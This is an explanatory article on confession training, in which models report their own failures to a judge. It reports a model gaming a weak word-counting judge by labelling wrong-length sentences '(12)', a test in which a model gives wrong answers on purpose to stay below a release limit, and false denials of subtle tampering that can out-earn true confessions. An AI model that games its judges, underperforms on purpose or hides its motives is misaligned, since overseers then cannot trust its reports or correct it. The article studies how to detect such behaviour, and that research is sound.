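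OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of exact lengths, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at spotting such failures in the main answers. But the model's confessions, trained with the same judge, became more accurate, and eventually it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

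OpenAI reports a 4.4% average probability, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations alone. The model would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations if it broke its instructions in 40% of answers, but to 44% if it broke them in 10%.

Barak and colleagues later compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. After training, the model was more likely to admit that it had failed an objective because it had behaved badly. Its confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model could deliberately give wrong answers because scoring above a limit would prevent its release. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer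 would probably care more about the motive than about the wrong answers.

The central objection is that honesty may not be the easier option when the judge can't recognise the problem. A commenter replying to Barak and colleagues argues that a model might then report what a person would conclude from easily visible evidence. A report of "this is fine" would be as hard to check as the original answer. Denial can also earn more reward than confession, for example if a judge accepts a false denial of subtle tampering 99% of the time because it can't find anything wrong, but accepts a true, complicated confession only 95% of the time because it sometimes misunderstands. The word-counting experiment doesn't answer this objection, since even a weak judge can confirm a miscount once someone points it out.

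A confession may also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and think reasoning text may reveal such problems better. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor often did worse with confessions than with reasoning text, though confessions sometimes helped. But confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning.

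Training the same network to answer and to confess could also affect its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that stays switched off while the main model works. This protects the main answers but doesn't solve the problem of rewarding a report that nobody can check.

Checking whether an agent opened a file is much easier. Developers can ask about every required file by name in the confession request and give the judge the log, so that a false "yes" earns no reward.
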